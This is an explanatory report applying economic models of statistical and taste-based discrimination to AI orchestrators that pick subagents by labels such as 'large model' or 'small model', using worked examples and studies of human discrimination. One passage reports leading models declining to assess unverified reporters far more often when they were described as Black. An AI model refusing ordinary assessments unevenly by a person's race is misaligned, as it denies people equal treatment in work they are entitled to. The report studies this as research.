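# Statistical and taste-based discrimination by AI agents toward labelled counterparts

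## Two reasons an agent might treat a labelled counterpart differently

Economists usually trace discrimination to one of two sources. Discrimination is taste-based if an employer would reject an applicant because of the applicant's group even knowing that the applicant was as productive as anyone else. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but uses the applicant's group to guess at it. Economists developed this distinction to study how people treat each other in hiring, lending and policing. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which pass work to other AI systems and to humans, often knowing little about them beyond a label.

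Suppose an agent has a software bug to fix and must choose between two workers. One is labelled "large model" and the other "small model", where size means the number of adjustable values inside the model. The agent has no other information about either worker, and it sends the bug to the large model.

The agent may have chosen the large model because it expected that model to be more likely to fix the bug. It may instead have expected the same of both models and preferred the one labelled "large", or expectation and preference may both have played a part. Repeating the choice does little to separate these explanations. If the agent picks the large model a hundred times out of a hundred, the cause could be a one-point edge in expected success or a slight preference for the word "large".

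Researchers who study human employers have the same problem. They send out identical applications under names that suggest different groups and count the callbacks. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, points out that a gap in callbacks may reflect the employer's bias or an accurate inference from group to productivity, and that researchers cannot tell which from the callbacks alone. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show with a formal model of hiring that a continuum of mixtures of the two produces the same decisions.

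The two-worker case is only slightly simplified. The agents here are language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, connected to tools so that their output can run commands, edit files or send messages. An *orchestrator* is an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and decides which of their answers to act on. In the Research feature built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a lead agent delegates to specialised subagents that work in parallel. The Decoder reported that the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, a lower tier of the same family. Engineers had chosen those subagents in advance, but in other systems the orchestrator chooses. In one set-up of *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how models delegate, the orchestrating model receives a list of ten other agents with each one's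 vendor, size class, three main strengths and two weaknesses. One version of the list also includes pass rates by skill. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, note that selecting a subagent also determines the permissions it receives, so a choice based on a label may decide which agent can change the files.

### The terms, applied to the two workers

A *counterpart* is the person or AI system that an agent deals with, delegates to, plays against, judges or allocates resources to. Both workers are counterparts. A *label* is a statement of what the counterpart is, such as "small model", "human", "AI agent" or the name of a particular model.

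The *label gap* is the difference in how the agent treats two counterparts that differ only in their label. Suppose the agent picks the large model in 90 runs out of 100. It may be responding to the label, or it may favour whichever worker comes first on the list. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between pairs of product descriptions, and GPT-4 took whichever came first in about 75% of cases. Before attributing the agent's choices to the label, a researcher should therefore exchange the two labels and keep everything else the same (a *label swap*).

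An agent engages in *statistical discrimination* when it treats counterparts differently because it uses their labels to predict something that matters for the decision. If the task is to fix a bug, the agent is mostly predicting competence. In other tasks it could be predicting speed, price, honesty or willingness to cooperate. The agent's *prior* is what it expects from the label alone, such as that a large model will fix 80% of such bugs and a small one 60%. An agent engages in *taste-based discrimination* when the label itself changes how it treats a counterpart, even though the payoff it expects from that counterpart stays the same. Such an agent would favour the large model even if it expected both models to fix 80% of the bugs.

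*Individuating information* is evidence about the particular counterpart, such as the small model's record on its last fifty bugs. The *residual gap* is the difference in treatment that remains once the agent has that evidence. This gap often has causes other than taste. The record may be too short to outweigh a reasonable prior, or the agent may give the record too little weight.

### Taste without feelings

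In the economist Gary Becker's 1957 model of taste-based discrimination, employers suffer a disutility from hiring Black workers who are exactly as productive as white ones. We can study a language model's choices without deciding whether it can suffer a disutility. Under the definition above, an agent has a taste if changing a counterpart's label changes how the agent treats it while the expected payoff stays fixed. The cause might be an association between "large" and words of praise, or a habit left over from training. The definition doesn't specify the cause or imply that the agent likes, dislikes or feels anything.

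"Payoff" also has to be adapted. For an employer it roughly means profit, while for an orchestrator it means whatever it has been assigned to achieve, such as a working fix at low cost.

Laurito and colleagues define bias similarly. They had language models choose between goods and papers described by humans and ones described by language models, without explicit labels, and asked only what the models were "disposed to choose". They are less definite about the cause, and the choices fit both taste and mistaken statistical discrimination. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which machine-written prose arbitrarily improves a model's disposition toward the content, which sounds like taste. They also say that such a preference amounts to treating the style of the text as evidence that the product is better. That is a belief, and if it is wrong, the preference is a mistaken form of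 statistical discrimination.

Philosophers have an older version of this problem, which is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* contrasts a motivational reading, in which the trait must be among the decision-maker's reasons, with an explanatory reading, in which the trait only has to cause the treatment. The behavioural definition of taste fits the explanatory reading. The usual test, whether the treatment would have been the same without the trait, also fits that reading, and a label swap carries it out directly.

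The test's known weaknesses also apply to AI agents. If two causes are each sufficient, removing one changes nothing. An orchestrator with a strong habit of choosing the first worker on a list may show no label gap, even if the label would decide its choice when position gave no worker an advantage. It can also be unclear what to hold constant, because the expected payoff depends on everything the task rewards. "Small model" suggests lower accuracy, but also lower cost and a faster reply. If the orchestrator is instructed to keep costs down, changing the label changes the expected payoff even between workers of equal accuracy, and a preference for the small model would be statistical.

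### Where expectations about a label come from

A language model's training data usually includes a great deal of text about the labels it later encounters. Product announcements and benchmark tables tend to show larger models beating smaller ones. Other text describes humans as careful and chatbots as unreliable, or the reverse. A model can acquire a prior from this text without ever having worked with a counterpart of either kind. The prior may also be out of date if, for example, small models have improved since the comparisons in the training data were published.

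After that first stage, developers train the model further, using examples and feedback to encourage the behaviour they want. This can change what the model expects of a counterpart, or it can directly change how the model treats the counterpart. For example, training a model to defer to people might raise its estimate of their accuracy, or might teach it to defer regardless of its estimate, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

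The prompt, the text an agent receives for its task, can also lead it to treat counterparts differently. Under the guidance in *DecisionBench*, the model should delegate when a peer has a materially higher pass rate at the relevant skill, but not when the gain in quality is below the cost. An agent that follows this guidance will treat its counterparts differently based on evidence in the prompt. A label gap measured under one prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, and may well change under a different prompt.

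*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that artificial agents can learn to discriminate statistically. Its agents learned by trial and reward, with no language model involved, and had to choose partners in a social dilemma. They relied on easily visible traits that correlated with being a good partner and neglected the features that determined the outcome. They did this more when the population they trained in was more biased. This is a precedent for the idea that training can leave an agent with a shortcut, though a language model's shortcuts come largely from text about groups.

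### What a track record does to each kind

The distinction matters in practice because better information should reduce statistical discrimination but gives taste-based discrimination no reason to fade. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop at Harvard, gives the standard expectation that statistical discrimination "may vanish/attenuate" when the decision-maker has better information about the individual's fitness for the task.

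Suppose the agent's prior carries as much weight as ten observed bugs, with eight fixed for a worker labelled "large model" and six for one labelled "small model". If both workers then build up records of the same length, the small model needs two more fixes than the large one to draw level in the agent's estimate. That is a lead of 20 percentage points over ten bugs but only one point over two hundred, by which time the label has almost no effect.

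Another agent might expect the same success rate from models with either label, but treat "large" as if it were worth five extra percentage points of success. It would choose the small model only if that model led by about five points, whether the agent had seen results on two hundred bugs or two thousand.

Comparing workers with equal records is a poor way to tell a statistical discriminator from a taste-based one. If a large and a small model have each fixed 180 of 200 bugs, the statistical discriminator estimates a fix rate of 89.5% for the large model and 88.6% for the small one. If it must pick one and nothing else separates them, it picks the large model every time, as does the agent with a taste for large models. Their choices differ only when the small model has a modest advantage. If the small model has fixed 183 bugs to the large model's 180, the statistical discriminator picks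 the small model, while the taste-based one still picks the large model.

The operator's best remedy depends on which reason applies. If an orchestrator passes over small models because it underrates the particular ones available, the operator can add their pass rates to the prompt. If it passes over them because of the label itself, pass rates will help only where the difference in them is large enough to outweigh the label's effect, and the operator would do better to hide the labels or change the training. But hiding labels makes the orchestrator's choices worse where the prior is accurate and there is no track record yet, because the label is then the best information it has. This is why economists sometimes call accurate statistical discrimination "efficient".

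### Wrong beliefs, unfair averages and reasonable rules

Statistical discrimination is efficient only if the agent's beliefs are correct. In *inaccurate statistical discrimination*, the agent still uses the label to predict competence, but its belief about the labelled group is false. Bohren and colleagues describe two ways people come to hold such beliefs. Some rely on a stereotype that exaggerates a real difference, as when someone concludes from Florida's higher share of older residents that most Floridians are old. Others lack information. An employer may know the average for a whole population but not know that, in one group, mainly the strongest members apply. An orchestrator could easily make this mistake. It may know that small models generally fix fewer bugs, but not that an engineer tested dozens of them and put only the best two on its list.

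False beliefs are also easy to confuse with taste. The definition uses the payoff that the agent expects, so an agent that favours one counterpart because of a mistaken belief about competence is still discriminating statistically. Suppose two workers each fix 80% of bugs, but the orchestrator believes that the small model fixes only 60% and favours the large one for that reason. A researcher who knows the true rates may wrongly rule out competence as the reason.

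Accuracy does not make the practice fair either. Lever's *Statistical Discrimination* (2016) gives the example of an employer who turns away women young enough to have children because they will probably take maternity leave one day. The employer could have the statistics right and still be unfair to an applicant who plans no children, and arguably to one who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because his racist customers would leave. His refusal still seems discriminatory even though it serves his profits.

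This report uses "discrimination" in the encyclopedia's generic, morally neutral sense, which requires only that someone is disadvantaged because of a trait and leaves open whether this is wrong. Some philosophers would reserve the word for traits that mark out socially disadvantaged groups, which would exclude "small model". The economic analysis doesn't depend on this choice of definition. A small model that loses a bug-fixing job isn't necessarily a victim, although a human who loses work because of a false prior might be.

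Some label effects also have no payoff motive, yet most people would defend them. Suppose a company tells its orchestrator to get a human's approval before deleting any data. The orchestrator will go to a human even if it expects an AI reviewer to catch just as many errors. The rule is reasonable because the company can hold a person responsible. Onuchic calls this category institutional discrimination, a term she takes from the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager. It covers differential treatment that may come from organisational rules or from people following the law, and that need not involve prejudice or guesses about a group. By the behavioural definition, the orchestrator has a taste for human reviewers if "payoff" means only errors caught, but not if it also includes obeying the rule. Researchers can use either meaning as long as they state which one they chose.

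A norm can also have unwanted effects. Developers train language models not to let race, ethnicity or gender inform their judgments. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how far leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic trusted a report they could not verify, from a participant whose description varied at random across 6,600 sessions. The models often declined to assess the participant, and so treated the report as worthless. Where the gap was widest, they declined for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When they did give an assessment, they trusted the reporter described as Black slightly more. A rule against using race plausibly explains the refusals, while low expectations of Black reporters are hard to reconcile with the trust scores.

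## Economic models of taste and statistical discrimination

Economists have mathematical models of both kinds of discrimination, which predict how an agent's label gap should change as the agent learns more about its counterparts. The models come from labour economics, so most involve an employer, a worker and a wage.

### Taste as an extra cost

In Becker's model, an employer with a taste for discrimination acts as if dealing with one group carried an extra cost, *d*. Suppose two equally productive workers each ask for $20 an hour, and the employer's *d* for the second worker's group is $3. The employer treats the second worker as costing $23 an hour, and will prefer that worker only at a wage below $17.

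An orchestrator's *d* can be measured in expected success instead of dollars. If its *d* for small models is 0.05, it treats a small model it expects to be right 85% of the time like a large model it expects to be right 80% of the time.

Becker let *d* vary between employers. Onuchic explains that in equilibrium almost every firm is segregated, with the least prejudiced firms hiring only Black workers and the most prejudiced hiring only white ones. Real labour markets are not this segregated. Onuchic also reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that employers with a low *d* are more profitable, so in a competitive market they should eventually replace the others and the discrimination should disappear. Later models avoid this conclusion by making job search slow. In a 1995 model by the economist Dan Black, workers who know that some employers will turn them away settle for lower pay,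 so even unprejudiced employers offer them less.

### Guessing from a group average

Edmund Phelps's 1972 model has no *d*. The employer wants only ability but cannot see it, and has to estimate it from a noisy signal *s*, such as a test score, together with the average of the worker's group:

expected ability = (1 − *w*) × group mean + *w* × *s*

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the signal's error. A more precise signal raises *w*. A wider spread of ability also raises it, because the group average then predicts each member's ability less accurately.

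Suppose large models average 80 on some scale of ability and small models average 60, and one of each scores 80 on a test. If the employer gives the test score a weight *w* of 0.5, it estimates 80 for the large model and 70 for the small one. With *w* at 0.9, the estimates are 80 and 78. When scores are equal, the estimates differ by (1 − *w*) times the difference in group means, so the gap approaches zero as the test becomes a perfect signal of ability.

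In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) defined economic discrimination as pay out of line with productivity. They argued that an employer who uses correct group averages does not discriminate in this sense, because each group is paid what it produces. They were more interested in cases where two groups have the same average ability but a test measures one group less reliably. Their example was the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which researchers had found predicted college grades less accurately for Black students than for white students.

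Suppose large and small models both average 70, but *w* is 0.8 for large models and 0.4 for small ones because small models' scores are less reliable. If one of each scores 90, the employer estimates 86 for the large model and 78 for the small one. If both score 50, the estimates are 54 and 62. The lower reliability pulls the employer's estimates of small models closer to 70, whether they score above or below it. Across all scores these effects cancel, and both groups have an average estimate of 70.

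Aigner and Cain found two ways for an average gap to appear anyway. One is risk aversion, which leads employers to pay workers less when their ability is harder to judge. They doubted that this could explain real pay gaps, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 percent between workers with the same schooling. The other, which they took from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, is hiring only the workers with the highest estimated ability. The group with the less reliable test is then hurt by lower estimates for its high scorers, but gets no benefit from higher estimates for its low scorers, who aren't hired. They thought this was more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market.

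Suppose an orchestrator gives each task to the best candidate. If small models' test results are less reliable, perhaps because developers tuned many of them to a public benchmark, the orchestrator will favour large models even if it believes that the two groups are equally good on average. A low threshold for acceptance can reverse the gap. An orchestrator that accepts any worker with an estimated ability above 60 can accept a small model that scored 50 and reject a large model with the same score, because it gives the small model's less reliable score less weight. Bohren and colleagues call selecting only the best candidates cherry-picking and rejecting only the worst lemon-dropping, terms from an earlier paper on employers' attention. A researcher who tests only one of these situations could be wrong about which label an agent favours in the other.

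Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, proved a general version of the result. They compared two groups with identical skills in a market where each firm assigns a worker to the most suitable task and pays what the worker is expected to produce. If one group's signals are less informative, no firm pays that group more on average and some firms pay it less. That group is also worse off when firms must pay to interview workers.

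### One rule for an agent

The two models combine into a single rule. The agent calculates its expected payoff from each counterpart given the label and the record, subtracts the *d* for that label, and picks the counterpart with the highest result. Bohren and colleagues use nearly the same form, in which the employer's payoff from a hire depends on the worker's productivity plus a taste term for the worker's group.

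We can make the bug-fixing example exact with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about a success rate. An agent whose prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) expects a success rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and behaves as if it had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After the agent observes *k* successes in *n* tasks, its expectation becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). This is Phelps's formula with *w* = *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

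Let the prior for "small model" be Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.60, and the prior for "large model" be Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. If the two models then have identical records on *n* tasks, the difference in their expected accuracy is 2/(10 + *n*), which depends only on the length of the record.

If the records differ but are the same length, the two models rank equally when the small model leads by 2 + *d*(10 + *n*) successes. The 2 comes from the priors, as in the earlier example, while the taste term, *d*(10 + *n*), grows with every task.

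| Record of each model | Expected accuracy, small | Expected accuracy, large | Difference | Lead small model needs to draw level, *d* = 0 | Lead needed, *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.200 | n/a | n/a |
| 18 of 20 | 0.800 | 0.867 | 0.067 | 2 tasks | 3.5 tasks |
| 180 of 200 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.010 | 2 tasks | 12.5 tasks |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.001 | 2 tasks | 102.5 tasks |

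As the record grows, the lead the small model needs shrinks towards zero as a share of the record if the agent has no taste, and towards 5% if it has one. Short records leave little room for either kind of agent to change its choice. If the large model has 18 of 20 tasks right, a small model with a perfect score only ties when *d* is zero, and loses when *d* is 0.05.

The steady decline in the difference depends on the two priors being equally firm. Suppose the agent is much surer about small models, with a prior of Beta(60, 40). The mean is still 0.60, but the prior now carries as much weight as 100 tasks. After 18 successes in 20 tasks, the agent expects 0.65 from the small model and 0.867 from the large one, so the difference has grown from 0.200 to 0.217. After 180 successes in 200 tasks, it is still 0.095. A researcher who stopped at 20 tasks would probably conclude that the agent had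 a taste for discrimination, even though it had none.

The taste cost could also depend on productivity. Bohren and colleagues allow an employer to value each unit of productivity less when it comes from one group. An agent might, for instance, count a correct answer from a small model as worth 0.95 of one from a large model. Its taste cost would then rise with the small model's accuracy, from 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.045 at 0.90, and a longer record still wouldn't remove it.

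In their own model, Bohren and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover an employer's taste by observing its hiring standards when it has two different amounts of information about workers. The researcher still cannot recover the employer's beliefs, because a low and loosely held prior can produce the same choices as a higher and firmer one. The proof also requires the extra information to be of the same kind as the original, such as more customer reviews. Adding a code-review score to a bug-fixing record would not meet this requirement, since the agent might trust such scores more for one label than for the other. In data on real employees, employers' learning over time can serve a similar purpose, and Williams (2015), in *Discrimination and learning*, teaches a 2001 test by Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret that relies on it.

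### False beliefs that pass for taste

The priors in the table need not be true. Longer records reduce the influence of any prior, whether true or false, so a researcher needs the real success rates to tell an accurate statistical discriminator from an inaccurate one.

However, real success rates can mislead a researcher who does not know what the agent believes. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires anyone whose expected productivity is at least 6, whatever their group. The employer correctly believes that group M's average productivity is 5, but believes that group F's is 3 when it is actually 4.5. Because of this mistaken belief about F, the employer requires a test score of 6.75 from members of F and 6.25 from members of M.

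Suppose a researcher sees these two cut-offs, knows the true averages and assumes that the employer knows them too. F's true average of 4.5 explains only part of the higher cut-off. To explain the rest, the researcher concludes that the employer requires an expected productivity of 6.3 from members of F but only 6 from members of M. The researcher therefore measures a taste of 0.3, although the employer has none.

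The error can also hide part of a real taste. If the employer overrates group F, believing it averages 5, the same two cut-offs imply a true threshold of 6.4 for F. The researcher, still assuming accurate beliefs, again calculates 6.3 and understates the taste by a quarter.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half of the papers tried to separate taste from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether the beliefs involved were accurate.

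One reason for the neglect is an old argument that false beliefs cannot last. Aigner and Cain granted that a persistent mistake about a group is "analytically equivalent" to a taste, but they expected competition to drive out employers who made such mistakes. They even found mistakes harder to accept than taste as an explanation, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction in return for the lost profit. But they allowed that mistaken employers can survive if all current and potential employers make the same error. That possibility looks remote among human employers, but it is much less remote among orchestrators, since thousands of companies may run theirs on the same language model and share that model's errors about small models.

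### Evidence neglect

The rule above also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should move a prior. An agent may instead give the record too little weight. It still acts on its beliefs about competence, so it has no taste in the sense defined earlier, but its label gap remains even when the evidence should have closed it.

Suppose an agent counts ten observed tasks as one. After 180 successes in 200 tasks, its estimates would match those of a Bayesian who had seen 18 successes in 20, at 0.80 for the small model and 0.867 for the large one. A researcher who expected a difference of 0.010 would find 0.067, leaving 0.057 unexplained. A longer record would help in this case, because the agent's difference falls to 0.010 by 2,000 tasks.

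Longer records do not help a researcher distinguish statistical from taste-based discrimination in an agent's choices if the agent gives the extra length no weight. Such an agent might treat any long record as if it covered twenty tasks, perhaps because it registers the percentage and ignores the number of trials. It would then require a ten-point lead from the small model whether the records cover 200 tasks or 20,000. A Bayesian agent with a *d* of 0.10 requires almost exactly the same lead once the records are long. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher has to measure their beliefs, because only the first predicts worse results from the small model.

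An agent may also underweight the record for only one label. Bohren and colleagues mention work on people who update differently depending on the group. If each model had succeeded 180 times out of 200, an agent that gave the large model's record full weight and the small model's record a tenth of its weight would estimate success rates of 0.895 and 0.80. That difference is wider than if the agent had given both records a tenth of their weight.

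An agent can be right to give a record little weight. In Aigner and Cain's model, the employer is right to put less weight on the less reliable test. Similarly, an orchestrator may have reason to doubt a pass rate that someone typed into its prompt, or to suspect that the small model had easier bugs. Before calling the agent neglectful, a researcher has to establish how much weight the record deserved.

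The agent may also never have read the record. Onuchic describes a model by Bartoš, Bauer, Chytilová and Matějka in which attention takes effort and employers decide how much to give each applicant. When the job is selective and the default is rejection, they read applications from the better-regarded group more closely, because those are more likely to be worth the effort, and they miss good candidates from the other group. When the default is acceptance, they scrutinise the worse-regarded group more closely and catch more of its weak candidates. In both cases, this uneven attention often widens the initial gap between the groups. An orchestrator that must open a log file to see a worker's results faces a similar decision, and it might reasonably skip the small model's log.

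### Beliefs that come true

In the models so far, workers' abilities are fixed, and only the employer's assessment of them matters. According to Onuchic, Arrow argued in *The Theory of Discrimination* (a 1971 working paper, published in 1973) that workers' chances of showing their productivity to employers affect whether they invest in it. Two groups that start out identical can then end up with different skills.

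*Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) gives the best-known version. All workers start unskilled, and each can become skilled at a personal cost. The range of costs is the same in both groups. Firms then decide whom to place in a better-paid complex job. They cannot see who is skilled, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their belief about how many workers in the person's group are skilled.

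A hypothetical example shows how two outcomes can arise. Suppose the test passes 90% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled ones, and the firm gains as much from a skilled worker in the complex job as it loses from an unskilled one. The job is worth 10 to a worker, and half the workers in each group could acquire the skill for less than 6.

Suppose firms believe that half of a group is skilled. Out of 100 members, they expect 45 skilled workers and 15 unskilled ones to pass the test, so they give the job to everyone who passes. Becoming skilled then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%, which is worth 6. Half the group finds that worth the cost of becoming skilled, so the firms' belief is correct.

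If firms instead believe that only 20 in 100 members of the group are skilled, they expect 18 skilled and 24 unskilled members to pass, so they refuse even those who pass. The skill no longer brings any reward, so nobody in the group acquires it. Firms that come to believe the whole group is unskilled are then also correct.

Firms and workers are both better off in the first outcome, but no single worker can bring it about. In the second outcome, the firms' beliefs are perfectly accurate, but they helped cause the difference they describe. This makes it harder to call accurate statistical discrimination efficient.

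### The small model that nobody tries

An orchestrator can keep underestimating small models even if the models don't react to its beliefs. Suppose it initially estimates that a small model fixes 60% of bugs and a large one fixes 80%, and it always chooses the model with the higher estimate. In fact, the small model would fix 90% and the large one fixes 70%. As results come in, the estimate for the large model drifts towards 70%, which is still above 60%. Unless the large model has an unusually bad run, such as four failures at the very start, the orchestrator never gives the small model a bug. Its estimate for the small model therefore stays wrong, unlike the belief that firms end up with in Coate and Loury's model, which is true.

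Economists call this a learning trap. In a model by Komiyama and Noda that Onuchic reviews, a series of firms each hire whoever looks best on past hiring data. If chance makes a minority group look worse than it is, firms stop hiring from it and so never collect the data that would correct the error. Komiyama and Noda find that subsidies for trying uncertain candidates help, as does temporarily requiring each firm to interview at least one minority finalist. Similarly, an orchestrator could be instructed to send a small model some fraction of the bugs, or to collect a trial answer from one before deciding.

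Discrimination also depends on the type of task. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, whose work is also covered in Onuchic's survey, study a firm that chooses between two workers whose expected quality is almost equal. In some jobs, such as scientific research, the news that reveals a worker's quality is mostly good. The firm tries the slightly favoured worker first, grows less confident as time passes without a breakthrough, and soon gives the other worker an equal chance. In other jobs, such as night watch, the news is mostly bad. Every quiet night raises the firm's opinion of the first worker, and the second gets a shift only if the first fails. Much of the work that companies might give AI agents, such as routine data transfers, is like night watch because people notice only failures. In these jobs, a tiny difference in priors could determine which agent gets all the work.

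In an orchestrator's logs, a learning trap can also look like a preference that experience cannot change, because the orchestrator still picks the large model every time after 5,000 bugs. The economic models predict that the gap will shrink as the small model's record grows, regardless of how long the orchestrator has been at work, and that record is still empty. Even an orchestrator that does try the small model may learn nothing lasting. Using a language model does not ordinarily change it, so each new session starts from the same prior unless the system stores the results and puts them in the prompt.

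### Where AI workers differ from employees

Coate and Loury's loop depends on workers deciding whether to acquire a skill, which a small model does not do. Its developers fixed most of its abilities before the orchestrator saw its label, and it does not get worse at fixing bugs when orchestrators don't choose it. But if orchestrators rarely chose small models, developers might put less effort into improving them, and the low prior would become accurate for the whole category. This is a conjecture by analogy, and the process would be much slower than one worker's choice. The original argument still applies to human counterparts, since people who expect an orchestrator to ignore them have less reason to train.

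AI workers also don't negotiate wages or search for jobs, so Becker's predictions about segregation and Black's about search have no direct equivalent. Vendors set the prices, but a researcher can still measure an orchestrator's taste by finding how much cheaper a small model must be before the orchestrator picks it over a large one with the same expected accuracy.

In the labour models, a label always covers many individuals of differing ability. This is true of "human" and "small model" but not of a specific model's name, because every copy runs the same program, although prompts and tools may differ. The variance of ability within a specific model's label is therefore close to zero, and so is *w* in Phelps's formula. An agent that already knew the model thoroughly would be right to ignore a short record from one copy, but an agent that did not know it well should treat any copy's record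 as evidence about all of them.

The economic models also treat *d* as a fixed trait of the employer. In a language model, *d* may change with the prompt, and adding a 200-task record changes the prompt. If the label then has less influence only because it is a smaller part of the text, taste-based discrimination would shrink as the record grew, and the researcher would mistake it for statistical discrimination.

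## How studies of people have separated taste from beliefs

A gap in treatment between labels could come from many mixtures of taste and belief, so researchers who study people change another part of the decision and see whether the gap changes too. They may vary whether the counterpart's behaviour matters, how much evidence there is about the counterpart, how long its record is, or which facts the decision-maker can see.

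### Two games with the same partner

In a trust game, one player receives money and can send some of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. In a dictator game, the first player gives away as much as they like and the second player makes no decision. Expectations about the partner's behaviour therefore matter only in the trust game. If players send less to one group in the trust game but not in the dictator game, this suggests that they hold different beliefs about the groups.

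Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, ran both games with Jewish students in Israel. Each partner's name was typical either of Ashkenazi Jews, whose families mostly came from Europe, or of Eastern Jews, whose families mostly came from Asia and Africa. In the trust game, players sent roughly half as much money to partners with Eastern names as to those with Ashkenazi names, even when they were of Eastern origin themselves. Only men showed this mistrust, and it was mistaken, since Eastern partners returned about the same share as Ashkenazi ones. The dictator game showed no such gap, and Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the cause was a false stereotype and not a taste.

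A small difference in beliefs can produce a large difference in how much players send in this game. The sender gets back 1.20 shekels for every shekel sent if the partner returns 40% of the tripled money, but only 0.90 if the partner returns 30%. A player who cared only about money would therefore send everything to a partner they expected to return 40% and nothing to one they expected to return 30%.

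The same students' stereotypes worked in favour of Eastern men in a third game. This was an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers offered Eastern men more, apparently because they expected them to react angrily to a low offer. A researcher who had run only this game might have concluded that the students preferred Eastern partners.

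Comparing trust and dictator games separates taste from beliefs only if a taste affects both games equally, and it may not. Someone might be happy to give money to a member of another group but especially hate being cheated by one, which would affect their choices only in the trust game. Beliefs can also affect gifts in the dictator game. Givers who think a group is poor may give it more, which could hide a dislike of similar strength.

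Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2026), in *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, used more games to separate these motives. A large random sample of Jewish Israelis played with partners who were women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Mizrahi (Eastern) Jews. The dictator game measured negative emotions and inclinations towards fairness, the trust game measured mistrust, and a competence game measured beliefs about ability. The study also included a donation game. Someone might dislike a group and still consider it reliable, and separate games let researchers measure each attitude instead of inferring one from the other.

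### Bargaining over baseball cards

The economist John List (2004) made a similar comparison in a real market, described in Autor's (2009) lecture slides, *Discrimination in the Labor Market Part II*. List recruited people at a sportscard show and sent them to buy or sell the same baseball card. The dealers, 41 in the buying part and 75 in the selling part, did not know they were in a study. List compared white men in their twenties with white women and nonwhite men of the same age, and with white men over 60. Dealers made worse offers to these other groups, which the study calls minorities.

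List then had dealers divide $5 between themselves and an anonymous person whose group they knew. He made sure nobody could see each dealer's choice, so they had no reason to hide any dislike of the group. Autor reports no strong evidence of animus from these experiments.

In another experiment, dealers bargained face to face with buyers and sellers. Every buyer had a maximum price, and every seller had a minimum. When List told dealers that he had set these limits at random, they treated minorities and white men similarly. When he said nothing about the limits, they made minorities worse offers. This suggests that dealers were using a customer's group to guess what price the customer would accept.

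Separate auctions showed that the amounts minority customers would pay or accept varied more widely, and dealers seemed to know this. A wider spread can justify a higher asking price even when the average is the same. Suppose a card costs a dealer $30. Every young white man would pay $60, while half of another group would pay $40 and half $80, so both groups would pay $60 on average. The dealer earns the most from the white men by asking $60, for a profit of $30 each. With the other group, asking $40 earns $10 per customer, while asking $80 earns $50 from half of them, or $25 on average, so the dealer asks $80.

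The bargaining experiment is flawed because List changed two things at once. The card was defaced and had no market value when the limits were random, but it was worth money when he said nothing about the limits. Dealers may have bargained less seriously over a worthless card, which could explain part of the difference. They also knew by then that they were in an experiment.

### Adding a review

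Researchers can test for statistical discrimination more directly by giving decision-makers information about the individual. Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang (2020) did this on Airbnb, where hosts can turn down guests. They used fictitious guest accounts to send requests to 1,801 hosts in four experiments. Without reviews, hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept guests with names typical of African Americans than guests with names typical of white Americans. When each guest had one positive review, the researchers could not detect a difference.

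Reviews that were not positive, and even a blank review, also reduced the gap, but a guest's own claim to be tidy and friendly did not. Cui, Li and Zhang took this as evidence that hosts had been guessing about guests and guessed less when they had credible information from other hosts.

Yet a host with only a taste against Black guests could behave the same way. Suppose a host accepts anyone they expect to rate at least 4 out of 5, but subtracts 0.2 for Black guests. Without reviews, the host expects 4.1 from everyone, so they accept a white guest but reject a Black guest, whose score falls to 3.9. After a good review, the host expects 4.5 from either guest and accepts both, because the Black guest's score is still 4.3. The gap in acceptance closes although the taste is unchanged. If the host had to choose between the two guests, they would still pick the white one.

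More information about applicants doesn't always narrow a racial gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent invented résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, each with a randomly assigned name that was typically white or African American. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, and improving a résumé raised callbacks more if the name was white. Employers may have read Black applicants' résumés less closely, or read them and trusted them less. The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and sizes of employer, and the researchers found little sign that employers were using the names to guess at social class.

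### Following the gap as a record grows

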